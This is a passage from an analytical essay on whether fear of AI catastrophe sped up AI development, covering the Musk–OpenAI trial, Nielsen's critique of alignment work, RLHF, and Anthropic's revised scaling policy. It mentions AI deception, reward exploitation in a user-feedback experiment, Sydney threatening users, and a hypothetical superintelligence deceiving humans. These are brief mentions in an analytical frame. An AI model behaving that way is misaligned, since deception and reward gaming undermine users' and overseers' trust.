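At the OpenAI trial, which opened in Oakland in April 2026, Musk testified that Larry Page, a founder of Google, had predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia and had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about humans. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said Page would not have minded AI wiping out all humans as long as the AI survived. He told the court that the insult was "the reason OpenAI exists." Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk also offered the jury a choice between a *Terminator* future and a *Star Trek* future, a clear example of the safe-or-unsafe framing.

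But Musk gave this testimony eleven years after the conversation, while suing for more than $150 billion, and in his emails from the time he wrote more about the danger of one company or person controlling AI. He wanted to call the lab "Freemind" to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", because it would be really bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. When a reporter asked for a comment that April, he told his aide that AI's power should be widely distributed, not controlled by any one company or person, and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

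The founders feared that nobody would control the machine, and also that the wrong person would. Spreading the technology widely is a remedy for the second danger, but it may make the first worse. In January 2016, someone whose name the court papers leave out warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, the lab's leading scientist, accepted part of this. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, he wrote, openness would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

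A founder who fears that the wrong person or company will own AI has a reason to race even if AI is easy to control. The emails therefore support the idea that fear led people to build AI, but only partly support the critics' thesis that the question of whether AI would be safe or deadly led them to build it.

### How the rivalry changed the plan

On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that its rival DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's entire staff. The next day, the founders raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000.

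Two months later Musk estimated that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He asked for a "high sense of urgency" and added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is a bad rule for deciding whether to join a race that could end in catastrophe, because it favors joining whenever the case is doubtful. In the earlier example, where the developer's risk is 20 percent and the rival's is 40, joining increases the danger if the rival is only 50 percent likely to build anyway. But a developer who overestimates that likelihood at 80 percent will calculate that joining lowers the danger from 32 percent to 28.

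OpenAI also helped the company it was meant to counter. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk, apparently with some pride, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to produce its latest results. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, wrote that a lab that could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing might be "making things worse", since Google could copy any advance for free.

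By July 2017, Sutskever had come to believe that caution required staying ahead. In an email that month, he told Musk and Brockman that to "be in the business of building safe AGI", OpenAI needed to have the best AI results every year, to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI (2024) published the email to show why it had needed billions of dollars. All four items on his list, which also included staff, were about capability. He reasoned that whoever leads can set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". A founder who believes this sees falling behind as the danger, so safety gives them no reason to slow down.

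To raise the money, OpenAI needed a company that could take investors, and the founders fell out over who would control it. A draft split of the shares from September 2017 gave Musk 51.2 percent. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever replied with the argument Musk had been using against Hassabis. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it should not have a structure that would let Musk make himself a dictator. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and said they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive.

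Their letter is the best evidence in the collection that the premise "I am more careful than my rivals" can be unreliable. Four people had founded a lab together because they distrusted someone else's power, and less than two years later they could not agree that any one of them could be trusted with such power. Musk told them he'd had enough. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the following month. In March 2023 he signed the letter asking for a pause and, according to OpenAI, started his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

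### What the court added

Musk's lawyers used Brockman's private journal to argue that the founders had wanted money. In a 2017 entry, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that he testified his stake was now worth almost $30 billion. Brockman said his main goal had always been the mission. That can be true, but the entry is still strong evidence that he was also thinking about money.

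Without disputing Musk's fear of AI, OpenAI's lawyers suggested through hours of questions that it grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk had told the court that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money on it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. While the jury was out, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that Musk was creating a company in "the exact same space" despite the risks he described, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money for AI that was both safe and powerful, and that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to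 his children.

Like critics, TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* argues that the founders feared AGI in the hands of a single organisation, that this fear led them to seek capital, and that the search for capital split the team and created the arms race. The emails support the first two claims. Whether the third is right depends on what Google and others would have done otherwise, which the trial could not settle.

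On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to PBS's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict did not settle whose account of the company's founding is true.

### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its initial $124 million funding round and contributed $25 million. Amodei had said in an interview that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and that people should take this seriously "at the very least as a tail risk". Altman made a much stronger claim in 2015, when he said publicly that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world.

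Anthropic's public case for working at the frontier also differs from Altman's first email. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company said it exists mainly because safety researchers need to work on the most advanced systems. This argument would hold even if Anthropic's rivals were just as careful. But it requires the company to keep its models about as capable as its best competitors' for as long as they keep improving theirs, so in practice it also leads the company to join the race. Anthropic published the statement two years after its founding, which makes it weaker evidence of the founders' motives than a private email would be.

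Amodei pushed to scale up language models quickly at OpenAI when nobody outside was forcing the pace, which complicates the picture of him as a cautious man dragged along by rivals. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a post by the blogger henryaj, quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of the episode. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for a single language model. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued for a more gradual, measured approach. By Hao's account, Amodei regarded scaling up language models as the fastest path to AGI, and he got his way.

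Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and that June launched Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their launch statement, they promised one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. They planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stayed ahead. They argued that a company with nothing else to sell could keep its research clear of commercial pressure. The plan kept the urgency of Sutskever's 2017 list but dropped its requirement for the best results every year. In 2025, when the company still had no product, investors valued it at $32 billion, and they will presumably expect a return eventually.

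### Did the people who feared AGI speed it up?

Some of the harshest criticism comes from insiders. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who run LessWrong, wrote that ideas about alignment, together with the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities, had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's writing, and the effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good. Habryka and Pace thought the effect on how soon AGI arrives was "quite large", and would feel better about a world without the three labs, though they were quite uncertain. Their admission deserves some weight because people rarely volunteer that their own movement made things worse. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted them in *EA, AI, and the rationality community* on Marginal Revolution and agreed about the influence, but did not regret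 it.

Torres goes further, and thinks it plausible that there would be no AGI race without the "doomers". Torres argues in Salon that many of them believed someone would eventually build AGI, and that they should do it because they were cleverer and more rational than other people. This is close to the argument for building first, but Torres offers little direct evidence that they reasoned this way. Altman's email, made public through a lawsuit, is much better evidence for the first half of that reasoning. Torres does cite a 2023 statement by Altman that Yudkowsky had interested many of them in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman was partly needling Yudkowsky for complaining about the race, but the facts about DeepMind's funding support him.

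Landau-Taylor also points to funding and recruitment. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, not far short of the $38 million or more that Musk gave, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Effective altruist conferences invited the labs to recruit from 2015 until about 2022. Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013 whether a campaign about the dangers of AGI might inspire people to build it. He writes that both knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible, and that neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. This is one critic's memory of private conversations twelve years earlier, but if it is accurate, the founders of the movement knew in advance that their warnings might have this effect.

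henryaj, who came to effective altruism around 2013, makes the most specific claim. A small group of effective altruists worked out early that language models improve predictably as developers make them bigger, and this took much of the risk out of spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run. henryaj compares them with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised that a chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard first kept quiet and urged colleagues to do the same, and pressed the American government to build the weapon only once the Germans seemed to be working on one. The effective altruists, in this telling, went straight to the second step when it was "not obvious" that anyone else was spending millions on training language models.

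### Would the race have happened anyway?

One objection is that there was a great deal of money in AI regardless of anyone's fear of extinction. OpenAI's own emails support this fairly well. In February 2016 Brockman listed what competitors were paying: about $1.25 million a year in an informal offer from Facebook's research lab, and $550,000 in cash from Apple. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000 graphics processors and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He also believed that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only lacked fast enough computers. If he was right, the pace of AI progress depended more on chip makers than on any founder.

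Yet Google had the processors, researchers and money to build something like ChatGPT, and the much smaller OpenAI did it first. A company also has to want to build such a product, and Hao's account suggests that even inside OpenAI, a large bet on language models needed someone who believed in it. Few people in 2010 were convinced that AGI was possible and near. More were by 2015, and by 2023 the belief was common at every large technology company. The worried investors and founders probably made the most difference at the beginning, when their money was hardest to replace, even though the sums were tiny.

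Defenders of the labs also point out that other companies joined the race without any such motive. Meta is a fair example, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016, when the company was already paying a lot to hire AI researchers. xAI is a poor example because Musk, its founder, has talked about extinction for over a decade, and if anything it supports the critics' case. The Chinese laboratories show that a company can race without the founders' worries, but most of them began competing on large language models after American companies had shown what there was to gain, and henryaj thinks the American effort spurred them on. The motives of companies that joined late don't show whether the race would have started without those worries.

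Some defenders accept that the safety-minded labs made large language models arrive sooner, and think this was good. They argue that because chips improve every year, companies that began scaling later would have had more computing power available and would have moved from weak models to dangerous ones faster, with less time to study the models in between. But chips also improved because the boom drew money into designing and making them. A later start might have meant worse chips too, and nobody has a convincing estimate of how much worse.

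Worried leaders may also have behaved better than others would have in their place. OpenAI publishes documents on what its models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests, and even xAI publishes something similar. Anthropic had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but offered it only as a private research preview. henryaj reports that the heads of nearly every leading lab now call for an international agreement to slow or pause, although he dismisses the regulator Hassabis proposed, to which labs would submit models voluntarily, as "much too little, much too late". An industry led entirely by people who found the danger laughable would plausibly have worse habits. The later history of the companies' safety frameworks is more direct evidence than their founding of whether good habits survive when a rival gets ahead.

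### The charge that talk of extinction is marketing

A different objection is that the founders never meant their warnings about extinction, and used them as a sales pitch to suggest that their products were very powerful.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this was "demonstrably false". His main evidence, in testimony on openparliament.ca, was that the concerns go back decades and that he had been in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. But he thought they were mostly desperate, a few years away from something that scares them, and hoping someone would step in and defuse the race. They generally don't believe anyone can, and Krueger thinks they are wrong about that. He also said that some want to make "tons of money" and that some want AI to replace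 humanity as the next step in evolution.

The emails between Altman and Musk are better evidence that they believed AI was dangerous than the age of the idea is, since anyone can use an old fear in an advertisement. In 2015 the two had nothing to sell, and they wrote to each other about the danger in private. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract talent, but the opening paragraphs they drafted for it don't mention extinction. They promise to benefit humanity and to keep power from concentrating. If fear had been their sales pitch, they would probably have used it there.

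OpenAI's founders knew that appearing to have a moral purpose was commercially valuable. Brockman wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", and told Musk that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us". By 2015 the founders were using a moral purpose to recruit people for whom they could not yet outbid Google. There is no reason to think that companies worth hundreds of billions are less aware of its commercial value.

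Private remarks from later years support Krueger. PC Gamer reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Musk's expert witness, described similar worries at Google DeepMind that "they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of". An executive who wants to look powerful gains little from telling a professor that he feels trapped. But he might gain from looking blameless, and if the business is making him rich, it is convenient for him to believe that he can't stop.

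### Motive and counterfactual

The motives of OpenAI's founders are fairly well documented. Altman thought that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should build it first. Musk thought the danger obliged him to take part. Both wrote this privately before there was any money in it. They also wanted control, and at least one of their colleagues wanted a billion dollars. For the other three companies, the evidence consists of public statements and critics' accounts. It shows that the founders or their backers were worried about AI, but not that this worry was why they built it.

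Founders' emails cannot show what Google would have done with its 100,000 processors if OpenAI had never existed. Google's plans and budgets from before December 2015, and a record of how they changed afterwards, would be better evidence. But they would not show what Altman and Musk would have done if they had been asking a different question about AI. Musk had already started or taken over several companies in industries he considered important to the future of humanity, and he may have needed little reason to start another.

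## How work on safety can speed up development

Nielsen argues that many alignment researchers have sped up AI development by making AI systems easier to sell. People can speed it up in this way without founding a company or believing that they are more careful than their rivals. Nielsen made this argument in a talk in April 2025, defended it in a postscript that June, and developed it in *Which Future?* in February 2026.

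### From a rogue machine to a better product

Nielsen starts with people who accept the safe-or-unsafe framing. If the main danger is a superintelligence that escapes human control, the obvious remedy is to learn how to control it. Many worried people have therefore gone into alignment or interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and some organisations have funded companies that promise aligned AI.

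The techniques safety researchers develop also make AI models do what customers want and keep the models from producing output that would alarm governments or the press. Better products attract money and talented people, and companies use both to build more capable models, so capabilities that could kill enormous numbers of people arrive sooner.

That is a problem only if aligned systems can be dangerous too. Nielsen thinks they can, because a superintelligence gives power to whoever directs it, and some people would use that power to dominate or destroy others. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with sarin gas in the 1990s, had more than 10,000 recruits, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. A company's model might refuse to help such a group, but Nielsen expects armies, and developers who dislike restrictions, to build versions that refuse less, often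 with the same techniques. Removing restrictions can also be cheap. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to give far more help with pandemic agents.

Nielsen does not want anyone to build uncontrolled superintelligences. He compares alignment to arm strength in an aspiring Olympic swimmer, who probably needs stronger arms but will get worse at swimming if they train nothing else. But he believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and he desperately hopes that he is wrong.

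The conclusion doesn't follow if nearly all the danger comes from loss of control. Alignment work that brought superintelligence forward by a month but made it much less likely to escape would then be worth doing.

### Safety that the market supplies

Market-supplied safety is Nielsen's term for safety work that companies do because it also serves their business. It can work very well. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fifty-fold in fifty years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. He said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. He had nothing more urgent to ask for, which suggests that the industry's safety is in good shape.

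AI companies have learned similar lessons. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users quickly taught it racial slurs and Holocaust denial. Nielsen thinks this failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop ways of keeping chatbots polite.

The market pushes companies to make products safer when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see what caused it. It does this badly for asbestos and cigarettes, which take decades to kill people, and for polluted rivers and carbon dioxide, which harm people who never bought the product. Nielsen expects much of the harm from superintelligence to be like this. Dangerous abilities may stay hidden in models for years, and they may come from the progress of a whole industry, so that nobody can trace them to one company. A company whose AI designs a new drug will take the credit, but it probably won't take responsibility if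 somebody else uses its know-how to build a different model and designs a deadly protein with it.

*Which Future?* compares making superintelligence safe with fire safety. Societies protect themselves with fire codes, materials that don't burn easily, and alarms, rather than relying on "safe" matches. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. Nielsen argues that a superintelligence's safety likewise depends on the world around it, so nobody can make one safe by working on the machine alone. Making the rest of the world safe is slower and more expensive, and the market pays much less for it. Companies do pay for alignment, so alignment work grows as they grow, and people come to mistake it for the whole of AI safety.

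Safety matches, which light only on a prepared surface, prevented accidents, but they don't stop arsonists. Nielsen makes much the same complaint about alignment, that it doesn't stop people who intend to cause harm.

### RLHF and the success of ChatGPT

Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model trained to predict text. The model contains a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, and may continue a question with more questions. People rank several of its answers to the same request, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then use the second model's scores to train the language model, by trial and error, to give answers that people would rank highly.

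OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, using nearly the same methods as for its earlier model InstructGPT. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's developers, says the models' raw abilities did not differ much on standard benchmarks, but ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

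ChatGPT's success is close to what Nielsen's argument predicts. A model with little new ability became a huge commercial success once alignment techniques had made it pleasant to use. But ChatGPT was also free and had a simple chat window, while OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers, so it's impossible to tell from the launch alone how much of the success came from RLHF.

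In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his decision to work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough for very powerful systems, because people cannot always judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and an AI might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But he thought researchers would struggle to make progress on harder problems before trying the basic solution. More ambitious approaches, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also use many of the same techniques.

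Christiano responded to the charge that he had sped up AI by saying that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time. He argued that developers could get nearly the same results by giving a model good conversations to imitate, and that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it unhelpful, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He expected that if people underestimated AI for longer, investment would come later but in a bigger rush. He guessed in a later footnote that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

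Habryka, the LessWrong administrator who thinks ideas about alignment played a large part in the founding of the leading labs, disputed this in the comments on Christiano's post. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. By his estimate, total investment in AI was $200 to $500 billion, so ChatGPT had added the equivalent of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that percentage, and thought it might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka answered that the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment and might count three to five times as much, which would raise Christiano's estimate to between three and ten weeks.

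Both men's figures are guesses, and they leave out a possibility that Habryka considered less likely but much worse, that ChatGPT made a huge difference to the race between companies. Christiano thought ChatGPT had mainly shown people how good language models already were, and that without it they would have found out from GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later.

They also disagreed about how well chatbots would have sold without RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and a similar one trained without it, and the differences were real but modest. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which soon became notorious for threatening users. He believed that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". If he was right, RLHF made a large difference,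 but he based his account of Sydney's training on another commenter's guesses.

Christiano's own account of the history weakens his claim that others would have done the same. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. People who worried about alignment tried it anyway. This is fairly good evidence that the safe-or-unsafe framing sped up the development of a commercially valuable technique, although it doesn't show by how much.

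The same history also poses a problem for Nielsen, who finds Christiano's defence thoughtful but unconvincing. Nielsen advises against most alignment work partly because companies will always pay people to do it. But if they will, one more researcher adds little and so speeds up AI very little. Alignment researchers speed up AI most when they develop something useful that companies have not yet thought worth paying for, and Nielsen's reason doesn't apply to that work.

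### What later research shows about capability and sales

More recent experiments suggest that safety training often makes models slightly less capable. *Safety Tax* (2025) examines reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training a model to reason made it less safe. Further safety training reversed this but lowered the model's accuracy on reasoning tests. Training it to refuse harmful requests outright improved safety more than a gentler alternative did, but also reduced accuracy more.

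Researchers have been trying to make models safer without making them less capable. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, and presents a training method designed to avoid it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the text a model first learns from had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also points out that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that have few drawbacks for them, so the techniques that spread will tend to be the ones that suit the business.

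The safety tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is made safer, doesn't refute Nielsen's argument that safety work can speed up development. ChatGPT succeeded without doing much better on benchmarks, and a company will accept a small loss of accuracy if the safer model sells better. Researchers who remove the tax also make it easier to release the next model.

There is very little direct evidence about sales. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) comes closest. It reports a live test of chatbots trained to earn "Love" reactions from users, in which each version answered at least a million prompts. A moderately trained version got 9.7 percent more Love reactions than the original, and an aggressively trained one got 28 percent more. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone, and the aggressive version had also learned to exploit flaws in its reward.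 Love reactions aren't revenue, but the test shows how a close relative of RLHF can make a product more popular without making it safer.

Some supposed safety research may not be about safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that when a safety benchmark correlates closely with general ability, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. Nielsen's argument then applies only trivially, since research that makes models more capable obviously speeds up AI.

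### The vulnerable world and Nielsen's alternative question

Nielsen's belief that even obedient AI is dangerous is based on what Bostrom in 2019 called the vulnerable world hypothesis. As Nielsen explains it, there may be some technology that inevitably ends humanity once people develop it. Nielsen considers a more extreme version he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill everybody, or at least 90 percent of people. A superintelligence that speeds up science might discover in a few years what humans would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found.

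One of Nielsen's candidates is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them and that they would spread unchecked. In 2024 several researchers who had been working towards mirror life published a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. The example supports Nielsen's fear, but it also shows that researchers sometimes give up work they consider dangerous.

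Nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true. Nielsen thinks it likely, while an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely. Sharmake, a commenter on Nielsen's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that no plausible physical technology could be a recipe for ruin, except in biotechnology and maybe nanotechnology. Those exceptions weaken the objection, since one recipe would be enough.

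In *Which Future?*, Nielsen proposes asking how a civilization can supply enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values, instead of the usual question of how to align an AI system. Keeping AI under control is still part of the answer, but no single success would be enough, because new technologies would keep bringing new threats. Even machines that replaced humanity would face possible threats from their own successors.

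The part about humane values matters because safety often depends on surveillance, such as inspecting for fire hazards or tracking nuclear material. Surveillance gives those who conduct it power over the people they watch. Nielsen hopes technical design can limit this power. For example, encryption could let a DNA manufacturer check orders for dangerous sequences without reading the rest of customers' orders. He admits nobody yet knows how to build such limits into surveillance generally.

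Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is one attempt to increase the supply of safety. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced the term in 2023. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without concentrating power. It resembles Bostrom's older idea of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *Which Future?* mentions a speculative example from Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs a biotechnology company, in which people would wear devices that detect nearby threats such as viruses and adjust the immune system in real time.

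Nielsen suggests that people deciding what to work on ask whether the work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. Most alignment research fails this test, while work on pandemic defences or on a pause passes it.

The test gives awkward results for open models, which anyone can download. Nielsen tentatively counts them as decentralising, since they take some power away from the companies. But they also let users remove the restrictions, one of the dangers that worry him most. Defensive work has a similar problem. It increasingly requires AI, so the people doing it strengthen the companies that sell AI. Nielsen struggles with this in his own work and has no solution.

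### When a safeguard makes the fall worse

In *AI safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) give a separate argument that safety measures can backfire. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but with chalk she will climb higher and may die when she falls, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

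Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The expected outcome is worse if AI is more powerful at the time of its first failure.
3. You should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people add safety measures than if they don't.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

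It follows that people should not add the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to choose a premise to reject. They don't object to aircraft maintenance checklists, for example, because those don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time.

Safeguards may do more harm than good even if failure is not certain. Suppose that without safeguards AI would certainly fail early and do 10 units of damage, while with them it might fail later and do 100. The safeguards are worth having only if they bring the chance of the later failure below 10 percent. If the later failure would do 1,000 units of damage, that chance must be below 1 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve as fast as the potential damage grows. Safety depends on fallible people and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas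 doing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger grew equally fast on average, danger would sometimes get ahead.

The argument is weakest where it focuses on the first failure. If people carry on after a small disaster, they may suffer the large one anyway, and withholding safeguards will only have added to the deaths. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, but one should still save it. They reply that an AI catastrophe, unlike the attacks, is not certain, and that a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. They add that AI that seems safe will attract funding and so may bring the catastrophe forward, as Nielsen also argues.

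LessWrong readers of Cappelen and colleagues objected that the argument assumes its conclusion and ignores the safety measure that Yudkowsky and others most want, which is to stop development. Stopping is more like persuading the climber to come down than like giving her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues could accept this, since they mention bans on some AI research among the possible consequences of their argument. Another reader found the argument excellent but noted that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment methods. This is a problem for the third premise, because there is no reason to withhold chalk if the climber will go just as high without it.

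### Whether the world would be safer with less alignment work

An unaligned superintelligence could be a disaster no matter who built it or how alignment research affects the pace of AI. It might not need a recipe for ruin. If AI systems ran most farms, factories and power stations, they could kill people by cutting off their supplies, and better vaccines and fire codes would not prevent that.

Nielsen agrees that some alignment work is necessary, but thinks companies will pay for plenty of it. This is more convincing for some problems than others. Companies have good reason to fix a chatbot that insults customers. They have less reason to find out whether a much more capable system might one day deceive them, because that harm is distant and hard to see, and would fall mostly on other people. Nielsen expects markets to fail under these conditions, so by Nielsen's own reasoning, some alignment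 research may need more people. Christiano also wants more research on cases where a model seems to have information that it doesn't give its users, and does not count every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised the possibility that a single superintelligence will dominate the world, in which case its alignment would matter more than anything else. Nielsen replies that alignment work has probably sped up progress towards such a system, while also making it less likely that one system will dominate. He admits this makes the issue very complicated.

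Aligned AI might also provide the defences that Nielsen wants. Chris Leong, another reader of Nielsen's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that d/acc and similar programmes only gain time, while an aligned superintelligence could protect people far better than human institutions can. Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement*, a 2025 blog post responding to Nielsen, describes what that protection might be like. Since deep discoveries can almost always be used for harm, a superintelligence that wanted to prevent mass death might keep people safe but living like pets, hiding its discoveries from them and deceiving them so that they didn't make the same ones themselves.

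Less powerful systems could help without taking charge, for example by finding flaws in software so that engineers can repair them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that safety research can make defensive systems more useful by ensuring that they follow instructions. But it warns that as AI takes over more of AI research, safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each one for safety research before a more capable one replaces it. An alignment technique that speeds up progress by attracting investment therefore has to do enough good to make up for the time it takes from other safety researchers.

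## What happens to safety promises when rivals advance

If the argument for building first guides companies, a developer that thinks its rivals are less careful should loosen its written safety promises when they catch up, because it expects a worse outcome if they win. Companies make these promises in their safety frameworks, which are published rules on the safeguards a company needs before it builds or releases more capable models. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all take competitors into account.

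### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.0, dated 15 October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

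Both promises had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the 2024 version set a condition that was much easier to meet. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the American government to regulate.

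On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". That version took effect on 8 July and appears to be the one in force in December.

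Anthropic gives safety as its reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace for everyone, and "responsible developers" could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time more bluntly that the company hadn't felt it made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

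This is the argument for building first, adapted for a company that is already building. Its premises are that others will carry on, that care makes the difference, and that "responsible developers" include Anthropic. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" and says only that it looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up its promise because it expected a careless rival to test it, before any had.

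Anthropic did not give up pausing altogether. An appendix on competitors contains commitments that mostly apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The appendix covers three situations:

- *Anthropic has a clear lead.* It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
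- *Every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument.* Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford.* It will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

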